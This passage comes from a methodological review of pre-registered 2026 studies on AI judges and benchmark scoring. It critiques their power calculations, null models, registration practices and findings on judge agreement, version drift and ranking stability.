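- The 95% interval for the difference in average score lies within ±0.10 on the study's scale.
- The 95% interval for the difference in the average of the worst tenth lies within ±0.20.
- Each model has at least 500 scores above the cut-off.
- Those scores fit the distribution that the method assumes.
- Each tail index changes by less than 0.05 when the cut-off moves 2 percentiles up or down.

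The claim then succeeds if the 95% intervals for the two tail indices don't overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10. If no pair passes, Zhou drops the hypothesis for that scoring method and labels the verdict "KILL".

Some tempting results failed the checks. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise its tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Later, with the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the difference between one pair of models was 0.139 and met every condition except stability.

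The KILL verdict is weaker evidence than it sounds. Zhou chose the sample size to give 80% power for a difference of 0.10, the smallest of interest, but used a formula for an ordinary significance test. In simulations, the actual pass rule had only about 46% power for that difference and reached 80% at a difference of about 0.15. When the true difference is exactly 0.10, about half of the estimates fall below 0.10 and fail automatically. The simulations also left out most of the earlier checks, and those checks can only make it harder for a given pair to pass.

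Zhou registered a cut-off at the 95th percentile but reported the 99th, and openly describes choosing it after seeing which fits were acceptable. The top 1% of 30,000 scores is 300, fewer than the required 500, and the stability check can't run because it would need a cut-off at the 101st percentile. Under the written rules, KILL was therefore the only possible verdict at the 99th percentile. Even without those two checks, the test would have had about 6% power to detect a difference of 0.10, by a rough calculation. Only one of the six pairs was similar enough to compare, and its tail indices differed by 0.095.

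Zhou reports that no pair passed at any of five cut-offs. Zhou interprets this as a failure to detect an effect, not as proof that none exists, and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion. The protocol was more useful for stopping false alarms, though Zhou has yet to show that it can detect a real effect in real data.

### What a pilot may decide

A team that sees data before freezing a threshold could tune the threshold until the claim is sure to pass. To prevent this, the team has to separate what it learns about the instrument from what it learns about the claim. It may use a pilot to set the number of items, the number of calls per reading, the treatment of unreadable replies and the rule for excluding ties, or to decide that the study isn't worth running. It must not see results on the final items before it freezes the threshold. To test whether model B beats model A, for example,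 the team can use spare questions to measure how often the models disagree, without looking at which one wins.

How large an effect has to be to matter should not depend on pilot data. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested whether training a model against faulty automatic checks harms its ability, and fixed its margin of 1.5 points before any pilot data existed. A pilot's effect estimate is also a poor basis for choosing the sample size, as Zhou's 0.28 shows.

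Pilot data should also stay out of the final analysis. Before registering the study of compressed models, Singh had seen one result for each of two pairs of models, so Singh excluded all 99 comparisons involving those pairs from the main figures. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) follows a related rule, under which researchers report the confirmatory results alongside any pilot results that shaped the design.

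This separation is harder to maintain when the threshold concerns the instrument itself. A pilot of replay agreement measures the same quantity as the replay test, so a team that finds 0.80 in the pilot knows that the judge will probably pass a threshold of 0.75. Zhu and Zhang suggest setting the tolerance from the pilot, for example at the 95th percentile of the observed disagreement. This tolerance can show that a judge has become less stable since the pilot, but not whether it was stable enough to begin with. To determine that, the team has to start from the intended use. It can simulate how often a judge with a given replay agreement would pick the wrong model in the final comparison, and require the lowest agreement that keeps this risk acceptable. If the pilot agreement is below that level, the team has to combine more calls per reading or find another judge.

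## Pre-registered studies of AI judges

Four pre-registered studies from 2026 tested the habits of teams that have no human ratings and so cannot measure how well their AI judge agrees with people. Such a team may check the judge against a second judge, trust its verdicts more when it is confident, or rewrite the marking scheme until several judges agree. The team may also assume that a new version of the judge works like the old one but is stricter.

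### Checking one judge with another

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, asked whether a conclusion such as "system X beats system Y" is more trustworthy when a judge from a second company reaches it too. They used 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena, a public site where a user reads answers from two anonymous systems and votes for the better one. The battles covered nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairings. Five judges evaluated every battle with the two answers shown in both orders, and if a judge's two verdicts conflicted, Han and Kim recorded a tie.

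Han and Kim froze and hashed the prompt, parser, sample, hypotheses and analysis code before requesting any of the verdicts they would analyse. Their first hypothesis restated the common belief that judges often disagree with people about single battles but still rank systems much as people do. It required the median judge to have a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) below 0.6 with the human votes and a rank correlation above 0.8 with the human ranking. The rank correlation is Kendall's τ, which equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a τ above 0.8 allows at most three reversals.

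The last column covers the 23 pairings in which the human votes had a significant winner. It shows how many significant conclusions the judge reached and how many of those matched the votes.

| Judge | Kappa with the votes | τ with the human ranking | Pairs reversed | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
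| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

The median τ was 0.667, so the hypothesis failed. Someone who had used only Haiku as the judge could have reported a correlation of 0.889 with the human ranking, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that another judge had a correlation of 0.167 on the same battles.

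Han and Kim made two changes after the freeze. They had registered six judges but dropped one, an open-weight model, because they did not open the hosting account it needed. By then they had seen the results of the three Anthropic judges. Dropping it could not have changed the first verdict, because even if the sixth judge had matched the human ranking perfectly, the median would have risen only to 0.778. They also changed the rule for combining the judges' votes, but none of the hypotheses used that rule.

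Han and Kim built a random-error model, a null for systematic bias, to find out what the rank correlations could show. The model keeps each judge's rates of ties and of agreement with the voters, but scatters the judge's disagreements over the battles at random. Every judge's τ fell within the range covering 95% of the model's results. With nine systems, τ therefore cannot distinguish a judge that favors certain systems from one that makes the same number of errors at random. A direct comparison of scores did show favoritism. With a win counted as 1 and a tie as one half, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than the voters did, and Flash-Lite scored those of its own developer, Google, 0.155 higher. Haiku scored its own developer's systems 0.104 lower than the voters did.

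The human ranking is uncertain too, because the votes had no significant winner in ten of the 33 pairings. A second set of votes could easily reverse several of those results. Han and Kim don't report how well two rankings from separate sets of human votes would match. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether 0.8 was a fair threshold for a judge.

The test of the second hypothesis, which concerned the check itself, used three small judges from different companies: Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, 80.4% of a single judge's significant conclusions matched the human ones, compared with 90.2% of those that two judges shared. The gain was significant (*p* = 0.002) and, taken alone, would suggest that everyone should add a second judge.

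The individual counts don't support that advice. Haiku and Flash-Lite each made one error, and it was the same one, so checking one against the other changed nothing. The whole gain came from pairing Luna, which was wrong half the time, with a better judge. A team that started with Haiku and added Luna would have gone from 22 correct conclusions out of 23 to 7 out of 8, with no conclusion on the other 15 pairings. Without human votes, the team couldn't tell whether its second judge was as accurate as Flash-Lite or as inaccurate as Luna.

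Collecting more verdicts from a poor judge didn't help either. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably found the human winner with 25 verdicts in 22 of the 23 pairings, while Luna failed to do so in 16 of them at any size tested, up to 100 verdicts. (Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim can't say whether the model or the setting was at fault.)

The last hypothesis was that the judges tend to disagree with voters on the same battles. In the 2,351 battles where all three small judges picked a winner, all three contradicted the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The hypothesis passed, but independence is a poor null for a claim about shared bias, because each battle has only one vote. If 15% of voters prefer the less popular answer, three judges that always pick the more popular one will all contradict the vote in 15% of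 battles without sharing any bias. Han and Kim say they cannot tell from their data whether the cause is shared bias or voters with minority preferences. The same doubt applies to a result they cite from Arena's own team, that voters agreed with twelve unanimous judges only 60.6% of the time.

### Predicting which web page will win

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* compared an AI judge's predictions with the outcomes of real experiments rather than with votes, which record what one person liked. Its authors work for Squoosh, which sells such predictions, and they list this conflict of interest among the report's limitations. The experiments were A/B tests, in which a website randomly shows each visitor the current page or a new version, called the variant, and counts how many visitors buy something or sign up. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, looked at screenshots of both pages and voted 16 to 20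 times on which had won, with the order of the images balanced.

The 330 tests came from a marketing agency's case library, where the variant had won about 76% of the time. A rule of always picking the variant would therefore score about 76%, so Squoosh's plans based every verdict on kappa, which is zero for that rule. The judge's kappa was 0.141, with a 95% interval from 0.034 to 0.248, so it did slightly better than chance.

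Squoosh then checked the labels by recalculating each test's significance from the visitor counts. Of the 336 recorded winners, 148 (44%) came from tests with no significant difference, and another 36 had no counts. On the tests with a significant winner, the judge's kappa was 0.108, with an interval from −0.049 to 0.264, so the evidence of skill was no longer conclusive. Kappa was 0.033 higher on all labels, which Squoosh interprets as a sign that the judge and the agency's editors share folk wisdom about which pages should win. That may be true, but the gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

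Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, did no better than Flash. On 159 tests, its kappa was 0.037 lower, with an interval from −0.152 to 0.076. The interval lies within the bound of ±0.20 that Squoosh had declared beforehand, so the report calls the two judges equivalent. That bound is too wide for the finding to mean much, because a coin flip, with a kappa of 0, is also within 0.20 of a judge with a kappa of 0.141. The interval is more useful than the finding of equivalence because it rules out a gain of more than about 0.08 from the larger model.

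Squoosh wanted to sell a judge that answers only when it is confident. When the company counted only tests with a lopsided vote, about half of them, kappa on the significant labels rose to 0.311, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.555. However, it had looked at four cut-offs, and it labels this result exploratory. The registered check used 109 other tests, and its locked plan counted only unanimous votes and allowed no search for a better cut-off. The judge made 33 unanimous calls, but a verdict of "confirmed" required roughly 140. Kappa on the 33 calls was −0.100, and the result was inconclusive under the locked rule.

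The judge was right in 25 of the 33 calls, or 76%. Squoosh's ledger of claims lists the slogan "~80% accurate when confident" as refuted. The variant had won 31 of the 33 tests, so always picking the variant would have been right 94% of the time. The judge picked the current page six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both tests that the current page had won.

Because there were only two such tests, the check had little chance of showing anything. With six picks and two wins, shuffling the labels can produce only three values of kappa:

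| Wins by the current page that the judge catches | Kappa | Share of shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 66.5% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 30.7% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2.8% |

Meaningless labels would produce the observed result more often than any other. The judge could have beaten the shuffles at the 5% level only by identifying both wins, and a judge with modest skill would often have missed at least one. An earlier version of the judge had already scored about 103 of the 109 tests, so they were not entirely new.

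The report's most transferable finding is that AI judges can agree closely with each other but poorly with real outcomes, so their reliability is easy to mistake for skill. Flash and Pro agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, and Flash with two different prompts agreed with itself at 0.88, but each agreed with the real outcomes at only about 0.2. In the registered check, 31 of the unanimous calls could be compared with an earlier run, and all 31 were the same. Squoosh calculates that, because the votes are strongly correlated, a panel of 16 carries about as much information as two independent votes.

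Human experts also agreed with one another more than with the outcomes. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B tests judged 50 pairs of pages. Their average kappa with one another was 0.53, and their kappa with the outcomes was −0.03. The interval for their kappa with the outcomes, −0.24 to 0.17, includes the judge's overall kappa of 0.141, so the result doesn't show that the experts were worse than the judge.

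### Making judges agree

If judges can agree and still be wrong, getting them to agree more may not make them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a way to improve a rubric without human labels. The idea is that judges disagree most where a rubric clause is ambiguous, so a team can find the ambiguous clauses from the judges' verdicts alone and rewrite them.

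Han and Kim used three public datasets with human ratings: news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies. A model split the rubrics into 75 clauses, and five judges applied each clause to a fifth of the items. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote 23 of the most contested clauses. The judges scored the remaining items with both the old and new rubrics. Han and Kim used the human ratings only to evaluate the outcome.

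Rewriting a clause might help simply because the new text is longer or contains examples. To control for this, the same editor rewrote 23 clauses drawn at random from those the procedure had not selected. This comparison isolates the claimed effect of targeting the contested clauses.

The plan specified nine tests and a correction for multiple testing. A change in agreement among the judges counted as an effect only if Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that handles several raters, changed by at least 0.05 and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. The table gives the nine results, with intervals that are not corrected for multiple testing.

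| Dataset | Agreement among judges, new rubric minus old | Agreement among judges, targeted minus random edits | Agreement with people, new rubric minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | 0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | 0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chat | 0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | 0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | 0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

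Only the first two results for the summaries were significant after the correction. Agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, but their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. A team without human ratings would have seen only the rise and concluded that its measurements had improved. Han and Kim note that they ran no equivalence test, so they can't claim that agreement with the experts stayed the same. But the interval for the summaries makes a gain of more than about 0.02 unlikely.

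They argue that the judges' verdicts show that a clause has several readings, but not which one the human raters had in mind. The editor picks one reading, and all the judges adopt it. Such readings can be odd. One medical criterion, for example, passes answers only if they ask the user no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Haiku correctly explained that an answer failed because it asked follow-up questions, but then recorded the criterion as met.

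The medical test was unlikely to succeed. The rule for selecting clauses limited the edits to 5 of the 34 medical criteria, and those 5 applied to only 15% of the items. Agreement on those items would have needed to rise by roughly 0.33 to raise overall agreement by 0.05. Simulating the threshold beforehand would have revealed this problem.

Han and Kim list every change to their plan with its date. After registering but before the evaluation began, they replaced the Google judge and relaxed a screening rule that Haiku had failed because of one tied pair. They also had to turn on some reasoning for GPT-6 Luna, which had failed the screening with reasoning off. Luna also had reasoning off in their study of rankings, which may explain part of its poor performance there.

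### Replacing a judge with its next version

Teams also change judges without meaning to change their scoring standard, for example when a developer releases a new version. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. They had consecutive versions of three open models score the same research proposals, whose flaws human reviewers had already identified, and measured the change in score in standard deviations (SD). A judge with downloadable weights can't change during the study, so any difference beyond random variation is due to the new version.

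| Change of version | Shift on 48 selected proposals | Shift on a wider pool | Share of the top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 SD more lenient | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 SD stricter | 0.11 SD stricter, interval includes zero | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% |

The Qwen result alone refutes the claim that newer judges are always harsher. Three version changes are too few to show which direction is typical, and two later comparisons of commercial models also went in opposite directions.

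The new version of Mistral almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. It gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. Someone who compared only the averages would have missed this, called the new version more lenient and tried to correct for that. The fault depended on the prompt and the task, since a reworded prompt restored part of the spread in scores and the same model worked normally on code review.

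For comparison with the 59%, a selection unrelated to the old one would replace 70% of the top 30%. Because so many scores were equal, most of the new selection depended on how ties were broken. The old version was also unstable, and 38% of its top 30% changed when Zhang and Yang ran it a second time.

The study also tested whether the gap between versions arises because the new model knows more about the subject. If so, giving both versions the same facts about a proposal should close the gap. The placebo was facts about the general field but not about the proposal itself.

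| What both versions received | Qwen gap | Gemma gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.32 SD | 0.26 SD |
| Rubric and facts about the proposal | 0.24 SD | 0.23 SD |
| Rubric and placebo facts | 0.15 SD | 0.15 SD |

Without the placebo, the study could have reported that shared facts closed a quarter of the gap for Qwen, but the irrelevant facts used as the placebo closed more of it. Zhang and Yang conclude that the format of the added text matters and its content doesn't. The data support the claim about content better than the claim about format, because they rule out a content effect of 0.17 SD or more, while the effect of format was significant only for Qwen.

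The researchers froze the study in six stages, each time hashing the prompts, settings and analysis code before the judges produced any output for that stage. They recorded all 17 amendments before seeing the relevant results. One table lists the status and outcome of 24 tests and checks, including the failures. One failed test required a formula for converting old scores into new ones to account for two thirds of the average gap, but the formula widened the gap for both Qwen and Gemma. The researchers also report a difference that looked significant in an interim comparison of nine proposals but disappeared at the registered sample of 20.

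One replication in the table is inconclusive, as the appendix says, although the main text calls it null. In the original exploratory analysis, giving both versions a list of the proposal's actual defects closed the gap by 0.21 SD more than giving them a list from another proposal. The registered replication, with the Mistral models, found a difference of −0.08 SD, with an interval from −0.49 to 0.33. Its minimum detectable effect was 0.59 SD, nearly three times the effect it was meant to reproduce. By a rough calculation, it had about a one in four chance of detecting that effect.

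*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a registered audit of essay grading, tested 12 judges on 2,377 student essays. It also found an effect of version changes, all five of which shifted the judges' severity beyond the range expected under a permutation null, in one case by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on the same essays, but an ordinary agreement statistic would barely have separated the 12 judges, because their correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56.

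Two of Sunkavalli's registered predictions failed. After adjustment for severity, the largest reversal in the judges' ranking was 0.029, below the null threshold of 0.107. Sunkavalli also predicted "silent drift", in which a judge's severity changes while its agreement with people stays the same, but agreement also changed in four of the five version updates.

### Where the studies agree and what limits them

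Several of these studies found that judges can be consistent, with themselves or with one another, without being right. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, add that a judge can become more consistent in one way and less so in another. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6 from 1 to 0, its repeated verdicts on the same prompt became nearly identical, but the dependence of its verdicts on the prompt's wording rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054 on their scale.

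The usual measure of this dependence stayed at about 0.055 despite the rise. With only a few calls per prompt, it counts random variation between calls as an effect of wording, so a fall in that variation hid the rise in the wording effect. Feng and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a null in which all the supposedly different prompts were identical. The usual measure gave 0.041, and their corrected version gave −0.005. They then fixed success criteria for nine further studies. Seven met their criteria in full, including every study that retested the rise on new calls, items or prompts. One missed its criterion, and another met only its main one. The researchers have not yet released the plans.

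Most of the practical advice involves collecting some human labels. Han and Kim recommend a small labelled set both for choosing a judge and for deciding what an ambiguous clause means. Sunkavalli finds that 30 to 100 essays with human scores are enough to correct most of the error that calibration can remove. According to Zhang and Yang, checking a new version requires a minimum of about 24 proposals of known quality, or more if the judge is not working normally.

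These studies are smaller than their numbers of judge calls suggest. Han and Kim's rubric study made 129,770 requests, but its conclusion about agreement with people rests on three datasets, and the gain in consensus appeared in only one of them. Their ranking study has 4,000 battles but only nine systems, and its main positive result depends on one poor judge. The two studies also share four of their five judges, so they are not independent evidence about judges in general. Of the four main studies, only Squoosh's reports a power calculation made before the data were collected.

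The labels used to score the judges are weak. A single Arena vote may be unrepresentative, and nearly half of the agency's recorded winners came from tests that found no significant difference. A judge's low score in these cases is partly due to the labels. Running the judge more times can't fix this, but collecting several votes per battle would fix it for Arena.

The three teams behind the four main studies also kept their own registrations. They hashed their files or committed them to a repository, and none reports an outside timestamp. There is some reason to believe their dates, because each team published results that went against its hypotheses or, in Squoosh's case, its commercial interest. Using a public registry would have taken almost no effort, and readers would have had to take less on trust.

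## Pre-registered studies of benchmarks and model comparisons

A benchmark with fixed answers needs no AI judge, but its scores still depend on which answers count as correct, how a program counts them and whether the model has seen them before. Four studies from 2026 tested claims about scores assigned without an AI judge, and each set at least part of its plan in advance.

### The same predictions in a different order

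Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, kept models' predictions fixed and changed only the scoring. Most of their evidence comes from DocRED, a benchmark in which a model reads a document and lists the relations it finds, such as who was born where. The original annotators missed many true relations. Other researchers later published corrected labels, Re-DocRED, which add 10,887 relations to the 498 documents in the study.

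Papers in this field often report how much higher a model's F1 is on relations within one sentence than on relations that span several. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. With the original labels, this gap was 0.031 larger for a version of the model ATLOP than for a rival, P3M (95% interval 0.017 to 0.046). With the corrected labels, it was 0.005 smaller (interval −0.019 to 0.009). The shift of 0.036 is clearly more than noise, but the remaining difference is not, so the data show that the original difference between the models disappeared but not that it reversed.

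Lu and colleagues made 57 such checks on 21 pairs of models, and the order changed in 13. Three changes came from the new labels, ten from the cut-off that decides which predictions count, and none from a different scoring formula. All ten compare a fixed cut-off of 0.5 with the one each model normally uses, so they are one finding repeated on overlapping models. The fixed cut-off is also a harsh test for ATLOP and its relatives, which learn their own cut-offs and lose 47 to 61 points of F1 under the fixed one.

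The choice of scoring formula matters more in other fields. The researchers scored 16 translation systems with BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, and then with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. The order changed in 10 of the 120 pairs of systems.

If new labels move one model's score by 1 point and another's by 2, they can't overturn a lead of more than 3 points. New labels are therefore mainly a risk to the order of nearly tied models, which a leaderboard often has too few questions to separate anyway. Merely renaming the labels can't change an ordinary accuracy or F1 score, and the researchers confirmed that the shift is exactly zero. This null tests the scoring software, but it doesn't show how many changes of order to expect among near-ties.

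Tests of fixed predictions also support narrower conclusions than readers may assume. One published ranking, DREEAM above ATLOP, reversed under the corrected labels. The researchers used retrained copies for this comparison because the released models scored well below their published results. When they retrained both models on corrected training data, DREEAM led again, by 0.48 points (interval 0.07 to 0.88). The reversal shows that the published lead was fragile, but the result with corrected training data is more relevant to someone choosing a model to train today.

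### What the freeze covered

Lu and colleagues froze their plan on October 3, 2026. They registered three comparisons, none of which concerned a change in model rankings.

| Registered comparison | Estimate (95% interval) | MDE | Existing data at the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the apparent effect of training on corrected labels depends on how the scorer counts hits | 0.036 (0.021 to 0.050) | 0.020 | All model outputs |
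| How far the corrected labels move P3M's F1-based result | 0.039 (0.017 to 0.060) | 0.031 | At least three runs |
| How far the choice of cut-off moves a result on HacRED, a Chinese benchmark | 0.015 (0.003 to 0.027) | 0.017 | The three training runs behind the estimate |

All three were significant after correction for multiple testing. The researchers still downgraded the HacRED result to preliminary, because the quantity they tested differed from the one they had registered and had the opposite sign in one of the three runs. They labeled all 57 checks of model order exploratory, so no confirmatory test supports the finding in the paper's title.

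They state that the freeze locked the protocol but not the data. Their evidence for the date of the freeze is also weak. They kept the record themselves, and they rebuilt the repository's history before release to remove email addresses, so its commit dates can't establish when the freeze happened. Of 147 later amendments, 34 have no hash. A public deposit protects the files only from the day of submission onward.

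The amendments matter most for the paper's proposed remedy, which averages a comparison over several scoring choices and declares a tie when the averaged lead is uncertain. These ties covered all 14 changes of order on two translation test sets, but only 3 of 13 on the DocRED models. The researchers also claim that the averaged ranking tracks human ratings as well as the best single metric, but this relies on an equivalence margin of 0.10 that they chose after the freeze. With a margin of 0.05, the equivalence test passed or failed depending on the type of interval.

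The paper reports its failed predictions. One was a correlation of at least 0.7 between how far scores move and how unstable rankings are, but the result was −0.963. Lu and colleagues rightly call the test uninformative despite the strong negative correlation, which comes from six points on two tasks with very different scales.

### Items that improved and items that got worse

Two models can have nearly equal scores and still get different questions right, as Singh's audit of compressed models found. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) looked for the same pattern between successive versions of a model, using a method from psychotherapy research. Cacioli registered the study on the Open Science Framework before collecting data, then gave four small open models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% to 47.7%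 between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

Therapists use the Reliable Change Index to judge whether one patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. Here each question takes the place of a patient:

RCI = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / *S*_diff

*S*_diff = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²), with SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*) for each version

In these formulas, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the ten answers that the old and new versions got right. SD is the standard deviation of those shares across questions, and *r* is their reliability. To estimate *r*, Cacioli repeatedly split the ten answers into two sets of five, measured how well the two sets agreed across questions, and adjusted for the sets' smaller size. A question has reliably improved if its RCI is above 1.96 and reliably deteriorated if it is below −1.96.

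For the Llama pair, *S*_diff is 0.085, so a change has to exceed 0.167. A question that goes from 3 to 8 right answers out of ten has an RCI of 5.9. Because shares move in steps of 0.1, a change of two right answers in either direction is enough for either pair of models.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Questions excluded as always right or always wrong in both versions | 1,048 | 1,348 |
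| Questions left | 952 | 652 |
| Reliably improved | 321 (or 220) | 306 |
| Reliably deteriorated | 270 (or 206) | 254 |

The Llama column has two sets of counts because the paper is inconsistent. Its percentages for the 952 remaining questions imply 591 changed questions, while its percentages for the full benchmark imply 426. On either count, the net gain is much smaller than the gains and losses behind it. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law, while each improved in the other three subjects.

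However, the index marks too many questions as changed. It uses one average error for all questions, and most questions have almost no error because the model always gets them right or always gets them wrong. The average is therefore too low for questions with mixed results. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, their scores on ten attempts each will differ by two or more about 50% of the time. The index would therefore report a "reliable" change about 50% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The cut-off for that question should be a difference of five correct answers.

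A good null would test whether the changes are noise, but Cacioli's apparently tests only their direction. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, and the reported results match a shuffle that swaps each question's two sets of ten answers as whole blocks. Such a shuffle keeps every change and randomizes only its direction. If each of the 560 changed Qwen questions were equally likely to improve or deteriorate, the 95th percentile for either count would be about 299, which is the figure in the paper. The 306 improvements exceed it and the 254 deteriorations don't. This is weak evidence that improvements outnumbered deteriorations, and it doesn't show that the deteriorations are noise.

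For Llama, the paper reports that improvements and deteriorations both exceeded a 95th percentile of 229. They cannot both exceed it under this kind of shuffle, because more changes in one direction mean fewer in the other. A 95th percentile of 229 is consistent with the count of 426 changed questions, but the 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations are both below it. A test of whether questions changed at all should pool each question's 20 answers and split them randomly into two sets of ten.

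The main finding still holds because many of the changes are too large to be noise. Noise alone would shift at most about 12% of questions by four or more answers in ten, or about 75 of Qwen's 652. About 470 shifted that much. Only 306 questions improved, so at least 160 of these large shifts were declines.

Cacioli also compared the index with the usual practice of asking the Llama models each question once, without randomness. That method missed 179 of the 425 changes that the index found. Of the 329 changes it flagged, 83 (25%) were not changes according to the index. Those 83 are about 5% of the unchanged questions, not 25% as the abstract states.

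### A claim that failed 89 of 108 checks

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) is a randomized experiment with the strictest pass rule of the four studies. It tested whether two language models write more similar programs when given a psychological theory as labelled instructions instead of connected prose. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 each turned five short accounts into programs 16 times in each format, producing 320 programs in total. An evaluator that used no language model then changed the programs' inputs and compared how their outputs responded.

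One main measure was how much closer the two models' programs for the same account became:

*M* = 2 × (*d*_prose − *d*_labelled) / (*d*_prose + *d*_labelled)

Here *d* is the average distance between the models' responses under each format. The plan set 27 criteria, including that *M* be at least 0.15 and that its exact p-value be at most 0.05. All 27 had to hold whether the evaluator changed one input or two, and for both raw and ranked responses. This made 108 checks, of which 19 passed, and Panossian reports the registered joint claim as not supported.

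Only one of the 20 tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In that test, which used raw responses with two inputs changed, *M* was 0.517 (*p* = 0.001). With ranked responses, *M* was 0.069, below the threshold. Panossian had decided beforehand not to count an effect that appeared under only one kind of scoring.

Panossian states no MDE, and the experiment has only 16 independent units, regardless of how many programs it produced. By a rough calculation from the published results for those units, the MDE for *M* with one input changed and raw responses was about 0.30, twice the registered threshold of 0.15, so that test could easily have missed an effect the size of the threshold. With ranked responses the MDE was about 0.09, so those data count against an effect of 0.15. Nobody calculated how often a real effect would pass all 108 checks. If the checks were independent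 and a real effect had a 99% chance of passing each one, it would pass them all about a third of the time.

The other main measure was whether a program resembled the other model's program for the same account more than that model's programs for different accounts. The score is the share of 40 comparisons in which the program for the same account is the more similar one, so unrelated programs should score about 0.5. As a null, Panossian shuffled the pairing of the two models' responses 512 times for each format in each unit. The plan required the real score to exceed the average shuffled score by at least 0.20.

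In three of the four combinations of inputs and scoring, the shuffled average was almost exactly 0.5. In the fourth, which used two changed inputs and raw responses, it was 0.436. Ties probably lowered it, because the scoring rule counts a tie as a loss. If 13% of comparisons tie and the rest split evenly, the average is 0.435. Ties would be common, since between 82% and 96% of the values for each output were exactly zero.

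Subtracting this null changes the sign of the result. The labelled format scored 0.469, 0.031 below the expected 0.5, but its shuffled average was about 0.443 (the 0.436 covers both formats), so its margin over the null is +0.026. The shuffled average is the fairer baseline because ties affect shuffled programs too, but reporting only the margin could make a score below one half look like a small success. The margin was far below 0.20, and the two formats' margins differed by only 0.002, in favor of prose.

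Panossian's proof of the date is stronger than a timestamp alone. The plan assigned formats to programs using a future value from NIST's public random-number service. NIST published that value almost two hours after an outside service had timestamped the plan, so nobody could have fitted the planned analysis to the actual assignment, although practice runs with another assignment were still possible. Panossian discloses three earlier sealed attempts, abandoned before anyone read a result.

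One verdict involved a judgment after the fact. Three runs in the two-input stage timed out and the software repeated them, which broke a registered rule of one attempt per run. The software marked the stage "INVALID", but Panossian reports "not supported" instead. Neither verdict supports the claim. Panossian argues that the rule concerns the number of attempts, not the data. The argument is reasonable, but the plan listed the rule among its validity checks.

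### Using a test set twice

Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a small model to read reports of medical trials. The model takes an article, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, and classifies the outcome as significantly increased, significantly decreased or neither. The test set has 1,218 questions about 333 articles. Li registered four criteria on the Open Science Framework, and the released model met all of them.

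| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| Calibration error at most 0.05 | 0.017 |
| Lower log loss than a baseline that always gives the overall frequencies of the three answers | Lower by 0.860 (0.810 to 0.908) |
| Lower log loss than Gemma 4 31B, a larger model with no training on the task | Lower by 0.183 (0.116 to 0.260) |
| Macro-F1, the average F1 over the three answers, no lower than Gemma's | 0.925 against 0.867 |

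(Log loss penalizes a model for giving the right answer a low probability.)

Calibration error measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from how often it is right. Even a perfectly calibrated model has some error on a finite test, so Li simulated 5,000 test sets for such a model. The error was at most 0.0184 in 95% of them. The plan set the limit at this figure or 0.05, whichever was larger, so the limit was 0.05, which was too loose to make much use of the simulation. Gemma's error of 0.028 and the new model's error of 0.037 before calibration would both have passed. After calibration, the new model's error was 0.017, which is also below 0.0184. That is much better evidence of good calibration than passing the registered limit.

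Li calculated beforehand that the comparison with Gemma had 80% power to detect a true difference of 0.072. The width of the final interval implies a minimum detectable effect closer to 0.10, which is still well below the observed difference of 0.183.

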